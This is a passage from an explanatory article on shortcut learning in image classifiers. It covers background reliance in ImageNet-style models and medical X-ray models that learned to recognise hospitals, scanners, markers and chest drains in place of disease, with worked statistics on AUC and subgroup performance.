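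The 35% figure probably overstates the need for a suitable background. The network scored 85.95% on unedited pictures, 73.80% with same-class backgrounds and 53.58% with random ones. About 12 of the 32 points it lost were already lost with same-class backgrounds, so the editing itself seems to have caused some of the errors.

### Better classifiers used the background more and depended on it less

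Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models generally did better on pictures with the object removed, which gives some support to the idea that ImageNet scores rose because networks became better at using backgrounds. But these models also recognised more objects on the wrong background, and the background gap tended to shrink. The table gives figures for the least and most accurate models in each group, with accuracy on unedited pictures in the first column.

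| Model | Unedited | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, least accurate | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet, most accurate | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| Trained on nine classes, least accurate | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| Trained on nine classes, most accurate | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

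These findings are consistent. In the cow-on-sand example, the ground misled the classifier when the shape favoured "cow" by 3 to 1, but not when it favoured "cow" by 99 to 1. A network that gets better at recognising the object can also get better at using the background and still make fewer mistakes when the two suggest different labels. In the table, accuracy from the background alone rose by about 5 points in each group, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose by more than 20.

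If higher scores had come mainly from the background, the gap should have widened. The trend is rough, with only five models in each group, and the smallest gap (6.0 points) came from a model with mid-range accuracy. Still, the study gives no reason to think that progress on ImageNet wasn't real, although even the best models lost 8 to 13 points when the background no longer matched the object.

### Training on random backgrounds

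The most direct remedy is to train on pictures whose backgrounds don't predict the label. Xiao and colleagues did this by pasting objects onto random backgrounds. When tested on random backgrounds, their network was 71.53% accurate, compared with 53.58% for a network of the same design trained on unedited pictures. On pictures without an object, their network was about 15% accurate, barely better than guessing.

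Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited pictures from 85.95% to 73.23%. In the same paper, a network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, which still predicted the label, scored only 75.01% on unedited pictures. So about 11 of the 13 points lost seem to come from training on cut-and-paste pictures, and only about 2 from making the backgrounds random. Cleaner editing might prevent much of the loss.

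### Training for the worst group

A second remedy leaves the pictures alone and changes what training tries to achieve. Training normally minimises the average loss, where the loss on a picture is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the average loss of whichever group had the highest. For n training pictures, of which n_g belong to group g, the two goals are

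standard training: minimise (1/n) × (sum of the losses on all pictures)

group-robust training: minimise the largest value, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses in group g).

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. A network that got all 56 wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy on the training set.

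After standard training, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning what they had in common.

Memorisation also undermines group-robust training. The method gives each group a weight, raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses, and adjusts the network more in response to pictures from those groups. Once the network has memorised every training picture, all the losses are close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. With ordinary settings, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but made no difference on a second dataset, of celebrities' faces.

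Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by increasing the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength. With standard training, accuracy in the worst group fell further, to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every picture and fitted the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Group-robust training reached 84.6%. The researchers then tuned each method separately and also tried showing the network all four groups equally often.

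| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Groups shown equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the groups equally often. Group-robust training raised accuracy in the worst group by 3.4 points and lowered average accuracy by another 1.6. The average in this table is calculated as if 95% of the birds are still on their usual background. If that share changes, the standard network's average accuracy could fall a long way, while the group-robust network's would stay at or above 91.4% for any mixture of the four groups.

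The main limitation is that somebody has to know about the shortcut beforehand and label every training picture with its group. This was easy for Waterbirds because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves. The group labels need not be perfect. In the celebrity pictures, the label was hair colour and the misleading cue was gender. When the researchers defined the groups using "wearing lipstick" instead of gender and added four irrelevant properties, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with standard training.

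Later results for group-robust training are less encouraging. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compared methods on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures of dogs in which each breed usually appears against one background in training and a different one in the test. Group-robust training reached 80.6%, while two versions of standard training reached 77.5% and 80.9%. A network trained on pictures cropped to the dog reached 96.4% without group labels.

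### People use context too

People use context to recognise things, which is why they may fail to place a colleague they meet at the supermarket. When an object is blurred or half hidden, its surroundings are good evidence of what it is. On this view, it is sensible for a classifier to use the background, and removing the background would make it perform worse.

Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a recent model that matches pictures with text, on ImageNet pictures that a program had cropped to the object. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.2%. Cropping also lowered the accuracy of a network that identified species of fungi, from 47.6% to 45.0%. This makes sense because many fungi grow only in certain places, so the background can help identify them. The program sometimes cropped to the wrong object, which probably caused some of these losses, so they don't show exactly how much the models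 relied on the background.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people use backgrounds too, but argue that their models rely on them more, since a person can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures. This is plausible, but they did not test people on the edited pictures.

The cow and camel calculation suggests a better reply to the objection. A classifier that uses context well lets it change the answer when the object is unclear, but seldom when the object is clear. If a classifier calls a sharp picture of a cow a camel because of the sand, it has learned too little about cows or gives too much weight to sand. A person would need very strong evidence from the surroundings to doubt what they could plainly see.

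Context also helps only to the extent that the correlation behind it holds where the classifier is used. The factor of 19 came from the training pictures, and the right factor is 1 in a place where cows stand on sand as often as camels do. A classifier that infers the species partly from the valley is little help to a biologist who wants to know whether bobcats have moved into a new valley. Beery and colleagues similarly write that rare and novel events are frequently the most important ones to detect.

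A classifier can become more robust without giving up context. Janouskova and colleagues ran models on both the full picture and the crop and kept the more confident answer, after adjusting for how clearly the crop seemed to show an object. With SigLIP2, this raised accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to 84.3% on animals photographed against unusual backgrounds and from 82.1% to 82.4% on ImageNet.

### Background reliance in models of 2025 and 2026

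Many image classifiers now work like CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned web pictures, and it classifies a picture by finding the label whose text matches it best. Its training data were much larger and more varied than ImageNet, so it might depend less on any one background.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, on objects from ImageNet pasted into 1,137 scenes. Each pasted object replaced one already in the scene, so a bird might replace another bird or a television. They ranked the scenes by how similar the two objects were. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, from the most similar pairs to the least similar, and CLIP followed the same trend.

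The decline persisted after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position. But they had based their measure of similarity on image classifiers, and the curves looked quite different when they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or CLIP's text descriptions instead. In some scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less similar to what had been there. This happened more often in scenes such as rooms and streets than in natural ones.

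Researchers also tested models on scenes with the main object missing. Six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. Part of the problem may be how a network combines evidence from different parts of a picture. In one model, many patches of a picture pointed to the right object even though the final answer was wrong. A method that used those patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the pictures used to develop it.

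Changing the background on purpose can have an even larger effect. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) started with 50 pictures for each of 33 ImageNet labels and used an image generator to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some labels but fell by more than 50 points for others. The generator may also have altered the objects themselves, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

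The same study found that backgrounds cause few of CLIP's errors on ordinary pictures. The researchers hid parts of each picture to see which ones the model's answer depended on, then checked whether those parts belonged to the object or the background. By this measure, only 9.1% of its errors on ImageNet came from the background, while 46.6% came from confusing similar things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. The 9.1% is compatible with the 23.8-point drop because most photographs show objects in their usual places, where the background helps. Xiao's figures of 35% and 3% are compatible for the same reason.

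CounterAnimal is a collection of natural animal photographs, split into a set with common backgrounds and a set with rare ones. In tests by Janouskova and colleagues, SigLIP2 got 92.0% right on the common backgrounds and 82.4% on the rare ones. ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet, fell from 87.3% to 71.6%. SigLIP2, the newer kind of model, lost fewer points (about 10, against about 16), but it was also much larger.

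When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals, the drop shrank only from 15.6 to 11.5 points for ConvNeXt and from 9.5 to 7.9 for SigLIP2. Most of the drop must therefore have a cause other than the background, unless the crops still included a lot of scenery. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They found that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the pictures in the easier set and 46.6% in the harder one, but that the background accounted for a similar share of the errors in each (6.2% and 7.3%). They point out that the sets also differ in other respects, such as the poses of the flamingos.

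The same shortcut can make a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, report an object that isn't there. A model trained on many pictures of kitchens with refrigerators may report a refrigerator in a kitchen without one. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce such errors in three open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. One version of the method masks an object in a picture and trains the model to stop reporting it there. It also uses pictures with the object visible and the scenery masked, so that the model can still recognise the object. The paper reports fewer invented objects, with overall performance steady or better in most tests. These models have at most about nine billion weights, and much larger commercial systems may behave differently.

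## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays contain clues about which hospital took them. Images look different from scanner to scanner, and technicians place small metal markers beside the patient to show left and right. If one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than another, a model trained on X-rays from both can raise its score by recognising the hospital, much as a classifier can identify a cow from the grass around it.

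### The claim to outperform radiologists

Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, announced in November that Stanford University researchers had built a neural network, CheXNet, that could diagnose pneumonia better than expert radiologists working alone. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Another program had labelled the X-rays by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 conditions.

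To compare CheXNet with doctors, the researchers asked four Stanford radiologists to label 420 X-rays from the same collection. Nobody knew the right answers for certain, so they scored each radiologist against the labels of the other three and of CheXNet, and CheXNet against those of all four radiologists. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the pneumonia cases that a reader finds:

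F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

CheXNet's F1 score was 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one scored 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so it only just excluded zero. Perfect agreement would give an F1 of 1, and the low scores reflect how often radiologists disagree about pneumonia. The task was also narrower than a radiologist's usual one, because neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view.

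All 420 test images came from the NIH, like the training images, so this internal test could not measure how well CheXNet would read another hospital's X-rays.

### The same design at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet using 158,323 frontal X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept back a fifth of the patients at each of these two sites for testing. They used the Indiana images only for external testing of the pneumonia models.

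The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The table gives each model's AUC on each test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
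| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, by far the best internal result. On the Mount Sinai images alone it scored 0.805, about the same as the model trained only there (0.802), and on the NIH images alone it scored 0.733, slightly below the NIH model's 0.750. Training on both hospitals did not make the model noticeably better at reading X-rays from either, and its high score appeared only when the researchers ranked the two sets of patients together.

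### How pooling raised the score

The AUC compares random pairs of a positive and a negative case, and in a pooled test set the two patients may come from different hospitals. Suppose a program ignores the X-ray and simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Let a be Mount Sinai's share of the positive cases and b its share of the negative cases. The program is right when the positive case is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). When both are from the same hospital, the scores tie and count as half right. That has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding the two parts gives

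AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b).

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. If pneumonia were as common in these images as at each hospital overall, about 2,872 of the Mount Sinai images and 266 of the NIH images would be positive. Mount Sinai would then account for 0.915 of the positive images (2,872/3,138) and 0.202 of the negative ones (5,516 of roughly 27,312). Ranking the images by hospital alone would therefore give an AUC of ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.202), or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues did the same exercise and report 0.861. Their figure is slightly higher because pneumonia was a little more common in the Mount Sinai test images than at Mount Sinai overall.

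A program that never looks at the lungs can therefore beat every result in the table that comes from a single hospital. The same reasoning also accounts for the 0.931. In about 73% of the possible pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the one without was at the NIH. In 18.5% both were at Mount Sinai, in 6.8% both were at the NIH, and in 1.7% the patient with pneumonia was at the NIH and the other at Mount Sinai. Imagine a model that ranks all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, but within each hospital ranks them as well as the pooled model did. It would get

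0.730 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929,

almost exactly what the pooled model scored.

This match does not prove that the pooled model was recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were generally sicker, and 46.1% of their X-rays were labelled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 11.9% at the NIH. A model could score many of them higher than NIH patients because of disease visible in the X-rays. The model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned how rare pneumonia was at the NIH, yet it still reached 0.862 on the pooled images.

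Whatever the cause, the pooled score doesn't measure how well the model would help a doctor at a single hospital. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to decide which patients there have pneumonia, and it doesn't help that the model can rank them above patients in Maryland. The researchers set the threshold on each test set so that the model would find 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the pooled model raised false alarms for 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled set, but for 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both the NIH and Indiana. In Indiana, only 1.3% of the X-rays it flagged were labelled as pneumonia.

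The figure people usually quote from this study is the model's fall from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 in Indiana. The gap arose because the internal score was too high. The model scored slightly higher in Indiana than at either of the hospitals it had trained on when each was tested separately.

### How a network can tell hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

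The metal markers for left and right were especially useful to the network because their style and position differed between sites. The corners of the image, where the markers often lie, also contributed strongly. But the network could have identified the hospital even with the markers covered. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated the source. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that the network could use slight differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images, which would affect the whole picture.

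Similar cues exist inside a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners, while the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white, and these images also carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained and used only at Mount Sinai could also have gained from recognising the scanner.

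### From recognising the hospital to relying on it

One network can name the hospital from an X-ray, but a network trained to find pneumonia may not use the same information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing how well the hospital predicts pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia at each site. Every group had an overall prevalence of 5%, and pneumonia was equally common in men and women. In the balanced group, prevalence was 5% at both sites, and in the others it was higher at one site. The researchers trained a model on each group and tested it on new patients from the same two sites and on the Indiana images. The table also shows the AUC that ranking by hospital alone would give, calculated from the formula above.

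| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the internal score rose, reaching 0.899 in the group most skewed towards Mount Sinai, while the score in Indiana was only 0.641. The groups were the same size and had the same number of pneumonia cases, so the models had evidently used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai's sicker patients can't explain the pattern, since the internal score also rose when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from the NIH.

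The evidence that relying on the hospital made the models worse in Indiana is weaker. All four skewed models scored lower there than the balanced one, as expected if they had partly learned to recognise the hospital instead of learning about lungs. But only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays had pneumonia, so the scores are imprecise and the size of the loss is uncertain. The balanced model's 95% confidence interval, 0.645 to 0.819, overlaps with the interval of 0.552 to 0.730 for the model most skewed towards Mount Sinai.

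The shortage of Indiana cases also affects the study's main comparisons. Internal performance was significantly better than external performance in only three of the five. The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other site's X-rays, and the pooled model did worse on Indiana's. The two single-site models also scored lower in Indiana than at their own sites, but those differences could have been chance. With so few Indiana cases, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that the models worked as well there.

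Differences in labelling may also explain part of the drop. People labelled the Indiana images after reading the reports, while programs labelled the others. The program at Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A model trained on those labels learned a slightly different task, so some of its errors elsewhere may reflect different definitions of pneumonia. The researchers did not set an analysis plan in advance, and they acknowledge that they could not identify every difference between the three groups of patients.

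CheXNet could not have used the difference between these hospitals, because all its training images came from the NIH. But the study does show that CheXNet's score applied to NIH images in particular, since a model of the same design scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

Several of the same researchers then studied a single hospital system, Mount Sinai. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 23,557 of its hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tested whether a network could use an X-ray to detect a fracture and to predict five facts about the patient (such as age and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures, including the scanner, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

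The network did better than chance on all 20. It identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98 and a priority order with 0.79. For fractures its AUC was 0.78. A model that used only data on the hospital's procedures predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89. This is possible because staff who suspect a fracture may order the scan urgently or send the patient to a particular room, and the hospital records these decisions before anyone reads the image.

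To find out how far the fracture model depended on such information, the researchers built test sets that paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one that didn't. When they picked the comparison patients at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching the patients on age and sex gave 0.76, and matching on all five patient facts gave 0.67. When they also matched on the hospital's procedures, the AUC was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing.

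Matching does not make a fracture harder to see, so a model that recognised broken bones should have kept most of its score. This model must have been predicting fractures almost entirely from the kind of patient and how the hospital had handled the case. Anyone auditing a medical model needs to check more than age and sex, because a check limited to those two properties would have found nothing wrong here.

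The model was weak, however. It had only 572 training images with fractures, and the researchers shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels. They summarised the network's output in ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. The largest of these differences came from the scanner, so the summary was bound to keep information about the scanner and could easily lose a thin fracture line. The researchers made these simplifications to compare many models rather than build the best one.

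Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a stronger hip-fracture model, built by another team at the University of Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. It had about twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai model, 12% of them with fractures, and its developers first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The check was less thorough because fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide. Still, a network can learn to recognise fractures when it has enough clear examples of them, and the Mount Sinai model that relied on the shortcut had few.

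Badgeley and colleagues accept that age and a recent fall are good evidence of a fracture, and that a model is right to use them when it makes the diagnosis alone. But a doctor who knows from the notes that an elderly patient has fallen may count the fall twice if they treat the model's high score as separate evidence from the bone. In a simulation of this, not knowing what the score was based on caused a small loss in performance. Combining the image model's score with the patient facts as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both.

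### COVID-19 models

In early 2020, developers of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few images of the disease and often took them from a different source than their images of other patients. When every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from the other, a is 1 and b is 0 in the notation above, and ranking by source alone gives a perfect AUC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. A confounder here is a factor, such as the hospital, that is linked with both the image and the diagnosis.

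Researchers trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 models. The positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers' figures and from websites, and the negative images were the NIH collection. The networks did very well on new images from these sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

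DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, so an overly complex model was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so an X-ray labelled positive could show normal lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The researchers also changed the images directly. They swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave rose roughly a millionfold for the uninfected patient (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These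 were single examples, but they show that the network responded to marks and positions unrelated to the lungs. Other tests suggested that it also used genuine signs in the lungs, though the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of its performance.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on images of infected and uninfected patients from the same region, Valencia. The networks again scored high on internal tests and low on external ones. The images of infected patients came from several hospitals, and the others came from a single hospital in a different period, so the sources still differed.

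In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They cropped each X-ray to the lungs to remove markers and text. A network trained on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The second score is worse than guessing, which can happen when a cue linked to one disease in the training data is linked to the other in the new data. When both kinds of training image came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

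In many published studies, the comparison patients were children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate the two groups by the size of the rib cage.

These models probably did little harm to patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where DeGrave worked, reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether any used it for diagnosis. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. The models are better evidence of how researchers tested medical software in 2020 than of failures in its use.

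### Balancing the hospitals

The simplest precaution against a misleading pooled score is to report the AUC for each hospital separately, although this does not stop a model from learning the shortcut. Here, it would have shown AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 instead of the pooled 0.931.

Equal prevalence removes the benefit of recognising the hospital, as in Zech's balanced group, where the internal and external scores agreed. But achieving it by discarding images can mean losing most of the pneumonia cases. Mount Sinai had 14,515 X-rays with pneumonia and 27,881 without, so a developer would have to discard all but about 340 of the 14,515 to match the NIH's prevalence of 1.2%. Developers can instead show the network some images more often than others, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the four groups of Waterbirds pictures.

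Either method works only for differences that somebody has recorded. Balancing the Mount Sinai and NIH data would not remove the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department. Balancing also cannot help when one source has no positive cases. Janizek told the Allen School that the known techniques for weakening the link between disease and source fail when that link is perfect, so COVID-19 researchers needed different images.

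More relevant pretraining may also help. Haynes compared COVID-19 models that started from ImageNet weights with models first trained on other chest X-rays. Those pretrained on X-rays lost significantly less performance on unfamiliar datasets and depended less on areas outside the lungs. This fits the result from Adelaide, since a network that already has useful features for reading X-rays gains less from using a marker in the corner.

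### Testing at other hospitals

External testing became the standard advice after these studies. It catches any shortcut that works only where the developers trained the model, but can miss one that works in many places. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions appeared to some extent in both their datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both places, recognising men will also raise the external score. Chest drains, which show that a patient has already had treatment, can cause the same problem. A good external score is stronger evidence when researchers have also altered the suspected cues or matched the patients.

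In later tests, drops in performance from one hospital to another remained common, even with larger and better image collections. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from 25 hospital centres in the UK's National Health Service. The models performed adequately on British patients, at a level comparable to radiologists, but poorly on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung conditions.

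Shortcuts alone can't explain the result in Granada. The people who compiled the dataset had selected and cropped the images by hand, and 76 of the 426 positive X-rays showed no visible sign of COVID-19, so even a perfect reader would have missed those cases.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) used four large public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish. They trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on the other three, where performance fell substantially even though all the X-rays showed the chest from the same direction. Another network identified which collection an image came from with almost perfect accuracy.

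Two radiologists checked some of the labels in that study and often disagreed with them. In one case, a program had labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" even though its report said that nothing suggested pneumonia. Hospitals' collections differ in their labelling errors as well as their scanners, so a model's lower score on another collection may be partly due to errors in the labels.

A model can lose little accuracy at new hospitals. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a commercial Thai system trained on 874,858 X-rays from one hospital in Bangkok. Its AUC, averaged over the conditions it detects, was 0.994 at that hospital and 0.970 across 13 Thai hospitals. The system also located 77.9% of abnormalities correctly on average, which would be hard to do if it relied on a marker in the corner of the image. The developers ran the study themselves. They tested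 the system only in Thailand, so the study doesn't show how well it would work on patients and scanners abroad.

Most studies of newer medical models still don't let readers confirm that the model was tested on independent external data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data for many later uses) to medical images. They could confirm such a test in only 173 (24.5%).

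## Medical models that recognised treatment and doctors' markings

Some cues in medical images come from treatment the patient has already received. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Hospitals take many X-rays of collapsed lungs after the drain is in place, so a model trained on those images can learn to detect the tube instead of the air.

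Unlike recognising the hospital, this shortcut can still work in an external test, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains. Balancing the disease's prevalence between hospitals would not remove it, since a drain predicts the disease within each hospital. The model fails on untreated patients, who need it most because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless once treated.

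The formula for ranking X-rays by hospital, ½(1 + a − b), also gives the AUC of a program that detects only drains, if a is the share of collapsed-lung X-rays with a drain and b is the share of other X-rays with one. If a is 80% and b is 5%, the program would have an AUC of 0.875 at every hospital with those shares. If the patients with a collapsed lung were all untreated, a would be zero and the AUC would be 0.475, slightly worse than guessing.

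### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that Zech had built to reproduce CheXNet on the NIH images. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed one.

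The network's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. It had evidently learned something about lungs, since a network that detected only drains would have done no better than guessing on the untreated cases. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

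The network's precision was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for those without. These figures are harder to interpret than the AUC because precision, unlike the AUC, depends on how common the cases are. If the network had detected the same share of both groups, and the researchers had counted the same false alarms against each, having a quarter as many cases without drains would alone have lowered precision from 0.90 to about 0.69.

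Nobody added or removed a drain in this study, so the gap may have other causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that X-rays with drains also had more accurate labels. A collapse large enough to need a drain may also be easier to see, although the drain then shrinks it. Other researchers found the same pattern in both the NIH images and CheXpert, a Stanford collection, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

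### How an average hides the untreated patients

The table shows an invented test set of 1,000 X-rays with collapsed lungs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of cases that the model finds.

| Collapsed lungs | X-rays | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

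A developer who saw only the bottom row would expect the model to miss one collapsed lung in seven, but in new patients it would miss half. A test at another hospital would also give 86% if the same share of collapsed lungs there had drains and the model found those with and without drains as often as it did at the first hospital.

Choosing models by overall sensitivity can make the problem worse. A second model that found 99% of the treated cases and 40% of the untreated ones would have an overall sensitivity of 87.2%, slightly higher than the first model's, but it would miss 20 more of the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

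The AUC hides the subgroup in the same way. A random positive case comes from the treated group with probability w, the treated share of the cases. If the researchers compare both groups with the same X-rays of people without the disease,

overall AUC = w × AUC for treated cases + (1 − w) × AUC for untreated cases.

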